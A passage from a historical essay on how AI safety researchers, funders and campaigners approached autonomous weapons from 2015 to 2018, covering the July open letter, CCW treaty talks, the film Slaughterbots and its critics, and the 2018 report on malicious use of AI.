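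Fear of a backlash led different people to do opposite things. The signatories of the July letter worried that AI weapons would turn the public against their field, so they spoke out against them. Karnofsky worried that talk about AI risks would itself cause trouble. If Open Philanthropy paid people to think about misuse, he wrote, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, and governments might regulate AI too early or badly. The 2015 review had also called it premature to advocate regulation, only weeks after FLI had asked for a ban on one use of AI. (The two positions are compatible, because a ban on certain weapons need not restrict anything else.)

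This worry did favour technical research in Open Philanthropy's case. Its staff guessed that technical work, compared with work in law or policy, was particularly unlikely to lead to more regulation, and might even reduce the perceived need for it. Amodei and colleagues also warned that small accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust in automated systems". The fear of a backlash therefore helps explain why Open Philanthropy was wary of paying for advocacy, but it cannot explain the whole division, because the same fear led thousands of researchers to sign a public letter.

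### Would safety research improve weapons?

Researchers might also have avoided the subject because safer software makes a better weapon. This depends on who uses it. Take 1,000 missions, of which careful armies fly 990 and murderers fly 10. When a careful army's weapon fails, it kills one bystander, and when a murderer's weapon works, it kills 100 people. (The numbers are invented, and the example ignores everyone else these weapons kill.)

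If the weapons work 90% of the time, the armies' failures kill 99 people and the murderers kill 900. If safety research raises that rate to 99%, the failures kill about 10 people and the murderers kill 990, so the research prevents 89 deaths and adds 90. If only 5 missions in 1,000 were murderous, it would prevent about 90 deaths and add 45, while with 20 it would prevent 88 and add 180.

In general, let m be the share of missions that murderers fly, a the deaths from each accident and b the deaths from each successful massacre. Greater reliability saves lives only if (1 − m)a is larger than mb. If massacres are much deadlier than accidents, even a small m is enough to make greater reliability harmful. This leaves out that murderers may avoid a weapon that often fails, which would strengthen the case against reliability.

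There is little sign that anyone in the safety community kept away from weapons for this reason in 2015 or 2016, though a researcher who took it seriously could reasonably have done so. Russell told NPR, in the interview that GBH carried, that there were "many things we could do other than making better ways to kill people", but he was talking about building weapons, not about researching safeguards. Goose, a campaigner from Human Rights Watch rather than a safety researcher, came closer when he proposed to prohibit research explicitly intended for fully autonomous weapons.

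The researchers' own behaviour also counts against this explanation. They published their work on robustness openly, so arms manufacturers could read it too. By 2017 Dewey did say that people worried about a single hostile actor might prefer less openness in AI research, but he called this a shallow analysis of a question that needed full-time experts. The worry is also a weak objection to research on inspecting weapons or defending against them.

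### Tractability and the stakes

In an August 2016 FLI interview, published as *Transcript* (Conn 2016), Amodei explained why he worked on accidents. He wanted problems that researchers could "attack empirically today", where they could suspect a fault, test for it, find that they were partly right and try again. He found the warnings of Bostrom and of MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but preferred to stay close to systems that people were building or soon would be.

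This approach won over some sceptics. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said of the paper that "these are the right people asking the right questions". This pleased Amodei, who thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the subject's vagueness, because they could not see how anyone would work on it. He was also glad that journalists had written about serious engineers and not about Terminator robots.

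Misuse looked worse by this standard because a researcher can put a vase in front of a simulated robot a thousand times but cannot rerun an arms race. Still, parts of the misuse problem were just as testable. An engineer could have built a glass box and asked colleagues to cheat it, or tried to jam a quadcopter. The "smart hacker" in Amodei and colleagues' footnote would also have made a good experiment, as would a program to catch it.

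Open Philanthropy's view of tractability was not independent of Amodei's. In June 2016 Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the field was and what research he would be most excited to fund. He disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky and Dewey also appear in the paper's acknowledgements for helpful discussions. None of this was improper, and the shared judgement that accidents were tractable may well have been right, but the funder's agreement with the researchers adds little independent support for it.

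Dewey's point about the missing academic home is also only partly convincing. Altmann, Asaro, Gubrud, Roff and Scharre were working on autonomous weapons, several of them at universities. FLI had invited work like theirs in its 2015 call for proposals, which included the question of whether states should ban some categories of autonomous weapons. Dewey might have answered that he needed people who understood geopolitics and machine learning and thought about AI far beyond the present. Few arms-control experts fitted that description in 2017, but Open Philanthropy was funding some machine-learning professors to start thinking about transformative AI, though few of them had thought much about it before.

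The last stated reason was that emphasis on the far future. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%, and thought most of the subject's importance came from this possibility. He accepted that robotics could change warfare much sooner and that this could be important, but he planned to concentrate on the risks with the highest stakes, which did not include armed quadcopters.

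This explains fairly well why Open Philanthropy paid little attention to present weapons. It does not explain why technical research focused on accidents, because Karnofsky put the misuse of transformative AI in the same top category. The focus on accidents also depended on his belief that research on them in today's systems would carry over to advanced ones. He may have believed a weaker version of this about misuse, since he thought that work on drones could be a way into the subject.

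Karnofsky also hoped that technical work on accidents would eventually help with misuse. He reasoned that if accidents proved easy to prevent, people could then turn to misuse, and if they proved hard, the work on them would have been all the more valuable. This makes sense if both dangers are decades away, but the signatories of the July letter expected autonomous weapons to be feasible within years. In that case, this kind of misuse would come before researchers had finished working on accidents.

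Tractability and the stakes together explain most of what Open Philanthropy did, and its staff openly gave both reasons. These reasons explain much less of what FLI did, because FLI also cared about the far future but still campaigned against present-day weapons.

### One community or several

The division is easier to explain because, to some extent, different people wrote the letters and did the technical research. Roff, Walsh and Goose worked on the weapons campaign, while Amodei, Christiano and MIRI's mathematicians worked on accidents. Amodei did not quite count himself a member of the safety community. In an interview published by Conn, he told the risk researcher Seth Baum that he disagreed with the community about tactics. Amodei and colleagues placed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in a "futurist community", separate from machine learning. Karnofsky, too, saw fairly little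 overlap between the organisations that worked on AI risk and experienced mainstream AI researchers.

The leading figures and funders overlapped much more. FLI and CSER co-organised the January 2015 conference, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the conference, also signed the July letter, and Open Philanthropy describes him as a major donor to MIRI. Musk signed both letters and paid for most of FLI's grants, so he funded Roff's work on weapons as well as Christiano's on control. By May 2016 he was putting his time and a lot of money into OpenAI, which Amodei soon joined.

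The number of people who signed both letters is harder to establish. The journal version of the January letter, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), carried ten names. At least four of the ten also signed the July letter: Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the AI entrepreneur Dileep George. All four appear in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), but it prints only 30 of the 15,178 signatures collected by then, so the other six may have signed too. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) noted that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had signed the January letter. They are not among the 30 either, but may have signed in July.

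Signing a letter is also weak evidence of belonging to a community. Open Philanthropy admitted that it could not tell whether the January signers thought losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching. Etzioni signed the July letter and later praised the agenda on accidents, but still doubted the long-term dangers that had brought the safety community together.

At least two groups were therefore at work, with some of the same patrons and prominent supporters. People in each could reasonably assume that the other group was handling the other subject. Amodei told Baum that research is "a process of specialization" and that not everyone can work on everything. He was talking about researchers who leave social questions to others, but the remark applies equally to safety researchers who left weapons to campaigners. Specialisation works only if somebody does each job, and almost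 nobody in the safety community worked on the technical side of misuse.

Russell belonged to both groups, so the separation between them cannot explain why he treated weapons as a matter for policy. He proposed the July letter and argued in Geneva for a treaty. He also researched how machines can learn what people want. FLI gave that work its largest award to a single project, and Open Philanthropy later gave it one of its biggest grants to academics in the field. Yoshua Bengio also signed the July letter, and he then received a large grant from Open Philanthropy for research that Dewey listed under misalignment. Both men could have applied their technical skills to inspecting weapons, and Russell also had a background in arms control. On weapons, they instead supported the call for a ban, and Russell gave it a great deal of his time.

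## 2016–2017: the treaty talks and the film Slaughterbots

On 13 April 2015, three months before the July letter, Russell spoke to diplomats in Geneva on the first day of the second CCW expert meeting. He shared a session on the state of the technology with Scharre and Andrea Omicini of the University of Bologna. Gubrud, who was there for ICRAC, described the session in The New Atlantis (2015). Russell told the delegates that software could recognise faces and a thousand kinds of object about as well as people, and was better than people at controlling aircraft. He expected physics, not AI, to limit what autonomous weapons could do.

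Russell also criticised the whole discussion for dealing only with weapons that states might have soon. He wanted delegates to ask where an arms race would end and whether that end was desirable. He also asked whether people with long-term concerns about controlling AI should begin by arming it. The July letter had left out long-term control, the safety community's main worry, but Russell raised it at a meeting about weapons.

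Wareham (2015), the campaign's coordinator, recorded in *Report on Activities* that ICRAC asked Russell where AI researchers stood on the weapons. She prepared her account from notes and published statements. Russell said that defining autonomy was "straight-forward", and that it should be possible to examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allows meaningful human control. This was optimistic, since he had listed the definition as an open research question three months earlier, and Gubrud and Altmann had concluded that inspectors could not rule out a hidden autonomous option.

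Scharre told the same session that a person should stay involved as a "human fuse" in case a weapon goes wrong, and proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" for armed autonomous systems. Gubrud asked from the floor whether such talks would legalize the weapons as much as make them safe. Roff spoke the next day. According to Wareham, she had also given a talk on autonomous weapons at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January, so the people who launched the research programme there had heard about the subject in person.

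### What states asked for

About 90 countries attended the April 2015 meeting. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) reported that they widely agreed that controlling autonomous weapons was important, but not on how to do it. Wareham's account allows a rough grouping of their positions.

| Position in April 2015 | States |
|---|---|
| Ban the weapons in advance | Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan; Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine for the first time; Egypt, which was absent |
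| Keep a ban under discussion | Croatia, Ireland, Sri Lanka and others |
| No plans to acquire them, but no support for new law | Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom |
| Keep open the option of acquiring them | Israel, the United States |

In the opening debate, 18 states expressed interest in meaningful human control. France called the phrase "too vague", and the United States preferred its own wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Only Israel suggested that the weapons might bring benefits. The British delegation said it saw no "utility in a fully autonomous weapon system", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), but still did not support a ban. A government gives up little by banning a weapon it does not expect to use, so Britain presumably either doubted its own forecast or feared that a treaty would also cover weapons it wanted.

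The campaign asked states to replace the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts and then, at the CCW's review conference in late 2016, to give it a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. A third informal meeting took place from 11 to 15 April 2016 (Wareham, 2016, *Report on Activities*), and Roff and Moyes presented their briefing on human control there. On 16 December 2016 the review conference set up a Group open to all states, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 and submit a report, according to the text of the decision published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017). The parties did not give the Group a mandate to negotiate.

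### The Asilomar principles

Three weeks later, FLI held its second large conference, at Asilomar in California, and used it to find out what AI researchers and companies could agree on. Before the conference, the staff condensed published reports on AI into a list of principles and surveyed the participants about it. At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list and sometimes wrote competing versions of a principle. All the participants then voted on each version, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of them supported, as it describes in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

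Twenty-three principles passed. The eighteenth reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is considerably weaker than the July letter because it does not mention a ban, a treaty or human control over weapons. The 90% threshold may be one reason for the weaker wording. Arkin, Scharre and many Pentagon officials could have accepted this principle.

In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said the principle bothered him because it had no "operational form". Two countries could endorse it, he said, and each could then insist that it was only making its weapons more accurate, not racing. The two rival states in the earlier example could have endorsed the principle and built the weapons anyway. Bart Selman of Cornell made a similar point by distinguishing whether a race should be avoided from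 whether it can be. He still saw some value in the principle, since it might get countries to discuss the risks as they had with atomic and biological weapons.

The principles also divide the subject in much the same way as the documents of 2015 and 2016. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), the arms race comes under "Ethics and Values", while the five principles under "Research Issues" do not mention weapons. One of the five asks for funding for research on beneficial AI and gives four examples of questions. The first is how to make AI systems robust, "so that they do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked", which covers accidents and security. The others concern prosperity, the law, and the values and legal status of AI. In January 2015 FLI's list of research questions had included whether states could define and enforce a ban. Two years later,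 weapons appeared only as something to avoid. (Another research principle asks developers not to cut corners on safety, but that is about a race between teams building AI.)

### The cancelled sessions and the founders' letter

The Group of Governmental Experts was due to meet in April and August 2017, but both sessions were cancelled for lack of money. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, some states had not paid their contributions to the CCW, and UN rules required all the money for a meeting to be in place before it began. This cut the talks from ten days to five.

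That August, leaders of AI and robotics companies published an open letter to the CCW's members. Musk signed it, and by November more than 130 company leaders had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). In a passage Lawfare quoted, they warned that the weapons would allow armed conflict "at a scale greater than ever, and at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". The worry about speed did not appear in the July letter and is similar to Scharre's concern about accidental wars.

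The newsletter describes the founders' letter as supporting the discussions, which was a modest request. But unlike most of the researchers who signed in 2015, the founders could speak for companies that might one day sell the technology.

In November, over 200 Canadian and over 100 Australian scientists wrote to their prime ministers asking them to support a ban. Researchers' influence was easier to check now that they were addressing particular governments. Neither government joined the call for a ban that year.

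### The first meeting of the Group

The Group finally met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill chaired the meeting, and 86 countries took part. Teicher, who advised another non-governmental organisation, ICT4Peace, writes in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was the most visible and outspoken group, at least in public. By then 19 countries had endorsed a ban, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), compared with eight in April 2015.

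The experts on the first day's technology panel mostly warned about accidents. *Confronting reality* (Acheson, 2017) summarised their view that engineers would soon be able to build autonomous weapons but could not program them with the judgement needed to obey the law. At an event that the campaign hosted during the meeting, Russell showed delegates a film about weapons that work perfectly. Delegates could have concluded from the panel that the weapons lacked the judgement to be used, and from the film that they were too effective to permit. Both may be true, since a warlord who does not care about the law could still use a weapon that cannot recognise a surrender.

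The Group's report contained little that any state would have opposed. It concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for deploying them, and that the talks should not hold back civilian technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*. The Group also wanted to study further how people and machines interact. The campaign complained that this was "a roll-over of the unambitious mandate" (Common Dreams, 2017) and wanted governments to say what limits they would set on autonomy. Later that month, the CCW's members agreed that the Group should meet twice in 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018).

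### What Slaughterbots shows

Russell made the film, *Slaughterbots*, with FLI. It lasts about eight minutes and opens with a product launch, where the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone carrying a camera, face-recognition software and a small explosive charge. He promises that it can pick out "the bad guys", people with an "evil ideology" or the population of a whole city.

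The film then turns into a news broadcast reporting that drones have killed eleven US senators and that nobody knows who sent them. Later, swarms enter lecture halls at British universities and kill students who had shared certain political posts on social media. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* describes this scene. At the end, Russell appears as himself and says that thousands of his fellow researchers agree with him, but that "the window to act is closing fast" (Common Dreams, 2017).

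The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill exactly the people their owners chose, so the film is about misuse, not malfunction. This fits Russell's view that the campaign had relied too much on examples like the toy gun.

The film reached many more people than any of the letters. It had over two million views by 22 December 2017, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 70 million in its *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021). FLI had an interest in reporting a high figure, and a view may last only a few seconds. At least one politician, Andrew Yang, shared the film when he called for a global ban on autonomous weapons in January 2020, while seeking the Democratic nomination for US president (Slashdot, *Andrew Yang Warns Against 'Slaughterbots' and Urges Global Ban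 on Autonomous Weaponry*).

### Why autonomy lets killing scale

The argument behind the film is that with autonomous weapons, the number of people an attacker can kill depends on how many weapons he has, not how many operators. Somebody has to aim each rifle or remotely piloted drone, but a few people can launch as many autonomous weapons as they own.

Suppose ten people have 10,000 small drones. If they must fly each drone by remote control, and each attack takes ten minutes, they can use only 60 drones in an hour. If the drones are autonomous, all 10,000 can attack in that hour. If one drone in ten kills someone, the piloted drones kill 6 people and the autonomous ones kill 1,000. Killing 1,000 people in an hour by remote control would require about 1,667 pilots.

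If m pilots each carry out r attacks an hour and a share s of the attacks succeed, the pilots kill m × r × s people an hour, provided they have enough drones. A fleet of N autonomous drones kills N × s people, and this number doesn't depend on how many pilots there are. This matters partly because pilots can refuse to attack, just as the men who had to approve the warlord's targets in the earlier example could refuse.

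The drones still need some operators, however. If one person takes a minute to unpack each drone and switch it on, ten people need nearly 17 hours to prepare 10,000 drones. An army could automate this step, but a small group would find that harder, and would also have to buy, store and move the drones without anyone noticing.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Scharre published the best-known criticism of the film in *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He thought the film worked "great" as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology for a single drone of this kind existed, but objected to four further assumptions, which he called questionable at best and "completely fanciful" at worst. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence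 exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

These objections concern how large N is, how small s is and who owns the drones, not the scaling argument itself. Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn of FLI replied to him in the same magazine a few weeks later.

In a passage copied in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they wrote that the Switchblade, an American drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan designed to attack people, was already in mass production. This shows that armies buy small drones that kill individuals. However, a soldier watching a screen chooses the Switchblade's target, and no army had bought it to massacre a city. Scharre was right that governments had shown no sign of wanting that, but the argument in the reply does not depend on their wanting it, because a large stock of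 drones bought to fight soldiers could also kill civilians if the software allowed it. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* sided with Scharre, arguing that nobody was publicly developing such drones and that they were probably neither easy to make nor very useful.

Scharre's argument about defences was stronger. He called the film's line "We can't defend ourselves" a farce. Governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Chicken wire over a window, however, doesn't protect people when they go outside. The attacker also has an advantage if the defence stops each drone separately. A defence that stops 95% of 10,000 drones lets 500 through. If the attacker doubles the fleet, the defender must stop 97.5% to let through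 no more than 500.

But a defence may not have to stop each drone separately. Scharre had argued in 2016 that a fleet of identical weapons can fail all at once. This would also help defenders, because a jamming signal that defeats one drone might defeat all 10,000. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he added that a growing threat gives people more reason to invest in countermeasures. So the film exaggerates, but Scharre was describing defences that governments had yet to finish. Nicholas Weaver, a computer-security researcher who also developed cheap autonomous drones, called them "a hard research problem". In an article for Lawfare, he urged the US government to start funding the work straight away, with many small grants from the National Science Foundation. FLI had run a similar grant programme in 2015 but had not funded any research of this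 kind.

In his third point, Scharre said he thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell conceded much of this, telling Breaking Defense that no intelligence agency or inspectorate could find everyone who makes a few such drones. But he said a treaty could stop companies from producing swarms openly, and inspectors like those for chemical weapons might detect secret mass production. Without a treaty, he thought, swarms could become as easy to get as assault rifles.

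Whether governments could keep military drones from terrorists probably depends on the size of the drones. States have kept nuclear weapons from terrorists but have lost track of huge numbers of rifles, and a drone that fits in a hand is more like a rifle. Russell has the stronger argument here if armies buy such drones in large numbers. His inspectors would also have an easier job than inspectors looking for a hidden software setting, because a factory that fills millions of drones with explosive is hard to disguise.

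Scharre's last objection was that terrorists cannot mount large coordinated attacks. Russell and his co-authors replied that autonomy removes the need for most of the people such attacks used to take, which they called "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Autonomy does remove the need for people to aim the weapons, but someone still has to acquire and deliver thousands of drones. A terrorist group would struggle with both tasks and a government would not, so the unidentified killers in the film are less plausible than the dictators and warlords in the July letter.

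### Effects on public opinion

Campaigners had a legal reason to care about public opinion. Under the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, people remain protected by "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. If most people find autonomous weapons abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the weapons are already unlawful. States gave the clause considerable attention in April 2015.

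In Duck of Minerva (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter recalled testing the premise in a 2013 survey, which found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed the weapons. In December 2018, an Ipsos poll commissioned by the campaign found 61% opposed and 22% in favour across 26 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). The poll took place a year after the film but also after five years of campaigning, so it cannot measure the film's own effect.

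In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm the opposition was. He ran survey experiments that gave groups of Americans different descriptions of the circumstances before asking their opinion. Opposition weakened when the weapons offered a military advantage over the alternatives, such as better protection for American troops, or when other countries or armed groups were described as developing them. Carpenter objected to this as a way of measuring public conscience. In his reply, Horowitz (2016) called her earlier finding of widespread opposition persuasive, so their dispute was about what happens to that opposition once people have a reason to want the weapons.

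Horowitz's result suggests that *Slaughterbots*, which came out the following year, could increase support for the weapons it opposes. The film's message is that other people will soon have these weapons, and he found that this belief makes Americans more willing to develop their own. Russell's appeal at the end may direct viewers towards a treaty instead, but Horowitz did not test an appeal of that kind.

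In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control who had seen films such as *The Terminator*, and people who dislike armed robots may remember such films better. The finding also concerns years of Hollywood films, whose effect may differ from that of one short film, like *Slaughterbots*, that ends with a request to viewers.

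### Did researchers change any state's position?

In November 2013, states agreed to hold the talks, so the letters of 2015 did not prompt them. Kane, the UN's disarmament chief at the time, later wrote that sixteen countries had spoken in favor of such talks at the UN General Assembly that autumn. In a video message to the April 2015 meeting, she credited civil society, and especially the campaign, with driving international attention to the issue.

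Eight states supported a ban before the July letter. Three of them first said so at the meeting where Russell spoke. He may have persuaded one, but 50 campaigners at the same meeting were asking states to support a ban. Eleven more states had joined by November 2017, most of them before the film came out. None of the 19 was among the leading developers of AI, where the signatories had the most colleagues and presumably the most influence. The United States, home to Russell, Musk and FLI, kept its 2012 directive throughout.

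The most direct link between a researcher and a government's statement is China's opening speech in April 2015. According to Gubrud, the delegation cited warnings by Russell and Hawking, but he missed most of the opening speeches and had not seen the text. Wareham's summary of the speech mentions "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance, but not Russell or Hawking. The warnings Gubrud reports were also about superintelligent AI escaping human control, not about armed quadcopters.

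## From 2018: research on malicious use and judgements of the campaign

On 19 and 20 February 2017, nine months before Russell showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, 36 people met in Oxford for a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who had helped write the 2016 agenda on accidents, took part, as did Roff, Scharre and two of FLI's founders, Tallinn and Krakovna.

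The participants spent the first day on possible attacks and defences. On the second, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out of these discussions and appeared a year later. Fifteen of its 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy. The others included Scharre and a colleague from CNAS, two researchers from the computer-security company Endgame, and several academics. An FLI grant paid for part of the work. It may have been the grant to Bostrom's centre at Oxford, since that grant's summary had named "bad actors" as a source of danger.

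### Attacks on computers, people and politics

Brundage and colleagues considered attacks that AI already made possible or plausibly would within five years, and divided them into digital, physical and political ones. They left out dangers that arise without an attacker, such as wars that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons react ever faster, though they called these dangers urgent. The report therefore largely omits the July letter's "key question", whether to start an arms race.

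In digital security, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would weaken the trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fraudster writes 20 personal emails a day and one in ten works, which gives him 2 victims. If he sends the same email to 100,000 people and one in 10,000 falls for it, he gets 10. Software that wrote each of those 100,000 people a personal email, and succeeded half as often as he does, would get him 5,000. *Slaughterbots* makes the same argument about drones.

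Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a program that wrote Twitter messages to suit each target's interests, and many recipients clicked on the link in the message. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack by criminals or states that used AI, but expected one soon. In a survey they cite, 62% of respondents at a large hacking conference thought attackers would use AI within a year.

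The political part covers propaganda, faked videos and surveillance. In one scenario, a man called Avinash posts angry comments about corruption and orders smoke bombs for a protest. A "predictive civil disruption system" flags him, and a police officer comes for him at work and tells him that he can't argue with a system that is 99.9% accurate.

Avinash could argue that if the system watches 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning violence, and misjudges one person in 1,000, it will flag about 100 plotters and 10,000 innocent people. A government that mainly wants to frighten people out of protesting may not mind these errors, so it is hard to say whether his arrest is an accident or misuse.

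### Drones as a consumer product

The July signatories had mostly written about weapons that armies would mass-produce. Brundage and colleagues paid more attention to ordinary drones that people adapt for attacks. The Islamic State and Hamas had already used remotely piloted drones this way. Anyone could download open-source software for recognising faces, navigating and flying in swarms, which would let one person do far more damage.

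*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a strong ban on autonomous weapons as unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it. It also doubted that arms control would stop determined non-state attackers, as Kaplan had argued in 2015. It therefore considered other interventions. DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market, so regulators could achieve a lot by making a few manufacturers harden their products against hacking and tampering. Shops could restrict sales of potentially lethal models, much as they do with guns. Police could also watch for people buying explosives, since an attacker needs a payload as well as a drone.

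These measures are suited to stopping a lone attacker, who has to buy a drone from someone. They would do little to stop a government that orders its own, though a treaty might help there. For physical defences, the report lists radar, nets and lasers, but warns that they are expensive and incomplete. Airports can afford them, but crowded streets usually have no protection.

### Which recommendations are technical

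Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. They wanted policymakers to consult technical researchers, researchers to consider misuse when choosing what to study, the field to copy good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people to join the discussion.

The technical proposals are part of a longer list of research topics. Only some of the proposals would hinder an owner who means harm, though the report does not group them on that basis.

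| Proposal | How it works | Would it hinder a malicious owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses | No, it makes his system harder to hack |
| Formal verification | Engineers prove, for example, that an enemy cannot change the system's goals | Only if someone else decides what they must prove |
| AI-based defences | Software detects malicious programs or forged videos | Yes, it helps his victims |
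| Secure hardware | A chip restricts how people copy or use an AI model | Yes, if he cannot replace the chip |

Secure hardware comes closest to what inspectors of autonomous weapons would need. Brundage and colleagues describe a chip that has certain rules built in and would stop working if anyone tampered with it, so its owner could credibly promise to follow those rules. As far as they knew, nobody had developed secure processors specifically for AI. Their proposal is about AI in general, but an army might use such a chip to show that its weapons cannot fire without human approval. It could still keep other weapons without the chip, just as it could hide weapons without one of Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes.

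The letters had mainly asked for research funding and government action. The 2018 report also asked AI researchers to change their own habits, and perhaps to delay publishing some results. Its example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which fraudsters could use. Most of the report consists of questions for others to investigate. The authors built and tested no defences, and they said their main aim was to draw attention to the subject.

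### Did the letters delay research on misuse?

Safety researchers had no shared technical agenda on misuse before 2018, though parts of one existed. Computer-security researchers had been studying attacks on learning systems for years, and FLI's January 2015 list had included cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet analysed AI and malicious intent comprehensively, but they acknowledged a 2017 report that covered similar ground for US national security.

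Although this gap followed the July letter, the letter probably did not cause it, because signing a petition takes little time away from research. People at the Oxford workshop suggested instead that AI researchers might avoid the subject for fear that it would damage their field's reputation, cost them funding or bring premature regulation. Policymakers who knew little about the technology might then regulate it badly, which would confirm the researchers' fears.

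The delay was also fairly short. Amodei was at the Oxford workshop only eight months after the 2016 agenda on accidents came out. He and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written that agenda, also helped write the 2018 report, so if they had thought of misuse as the campaigners' job, they soon changed their minds.

### Misuse as a weapon

The campaign may also have led people to picture misuse as military robots and to neglect cyberattacks and surveillance. The best evidence for this is that the 2016 agenda cited only the July letter under "Abuse". But Open Philanthropy had named surveillance and cyberattacks in 2015, and two of the three parts of the 2018 report cover threats other than physical attacks.

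In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make a related complaint about more recent policy. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They argue that worry about hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has hidden what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and finding targets. Their main examples are the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. They say these systems contributed to the many civilian deaths in Gaza through error-prone use of personal data.

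Khlaaf and colleagues criticise an American executive order that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Almost no existing model had reached those thresholds, and a small model built to find targets could work with far less computation. They would control the data instead. They want developers to remove personal information from the training data of commercial models, and think military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from those models.

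The systems used in Gaza do not fit the categories of 2015 well. They help people choose targets but do not attack on their own, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them. When such a system picks the wrong man, it is an accident if the army wanted to spare civilians, and something worse if the army did not much care. This supports the complaint that safety researchers and campaigners left a gap between their subjects. But Khlaaf and colleagues blame that gap on a preoccupation with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a preoccupation that has little to do with the July letter.

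Complaints from people who work on autonomous weapons suggest that the letter did not lead the safety community's researchers to focus on the subject in the following years. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) says that autonomous weapons have recently received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, though the danger is nearer and requires fewer assumptions.

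### Experience, allies and mistrust

There is better evidence that the campaign gave AI researchers political experience. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020), which drew partly on anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats, reports that the researchers gained access to senior decision-makers and learned to anticipate what different delegations in Geneva wanted. FLI became a regular coordinator of international open letters. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) reports that the press also took more interest in autonomous weapons after the July letter.

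Haydn Belfield worked at CSER and had co-written the 2018 report, so he was judging his own colleagues. He accepted that they had not won a ban or stopped military research on AI, but credited them with putting autonomous weapons "firmly on the international agenda". He thought the campaign's prospects resembled those of the landmine and cluster-munition campaigns at a similar stage.

He also says the AI community played a key role in starting the UN talks. This is true only under his broad definition of the community, which includes campaigners and NGO staff.

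His clearest example of direct influence is from April 2018. Fifty researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that a centre it ran with the arms company Hanwha Systems would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on them. The demand was specific and the answer came quickly, so the boycott very probably caused the statement. But the boycott may not have changed the research, if KAIST had never planned to build such weapons.

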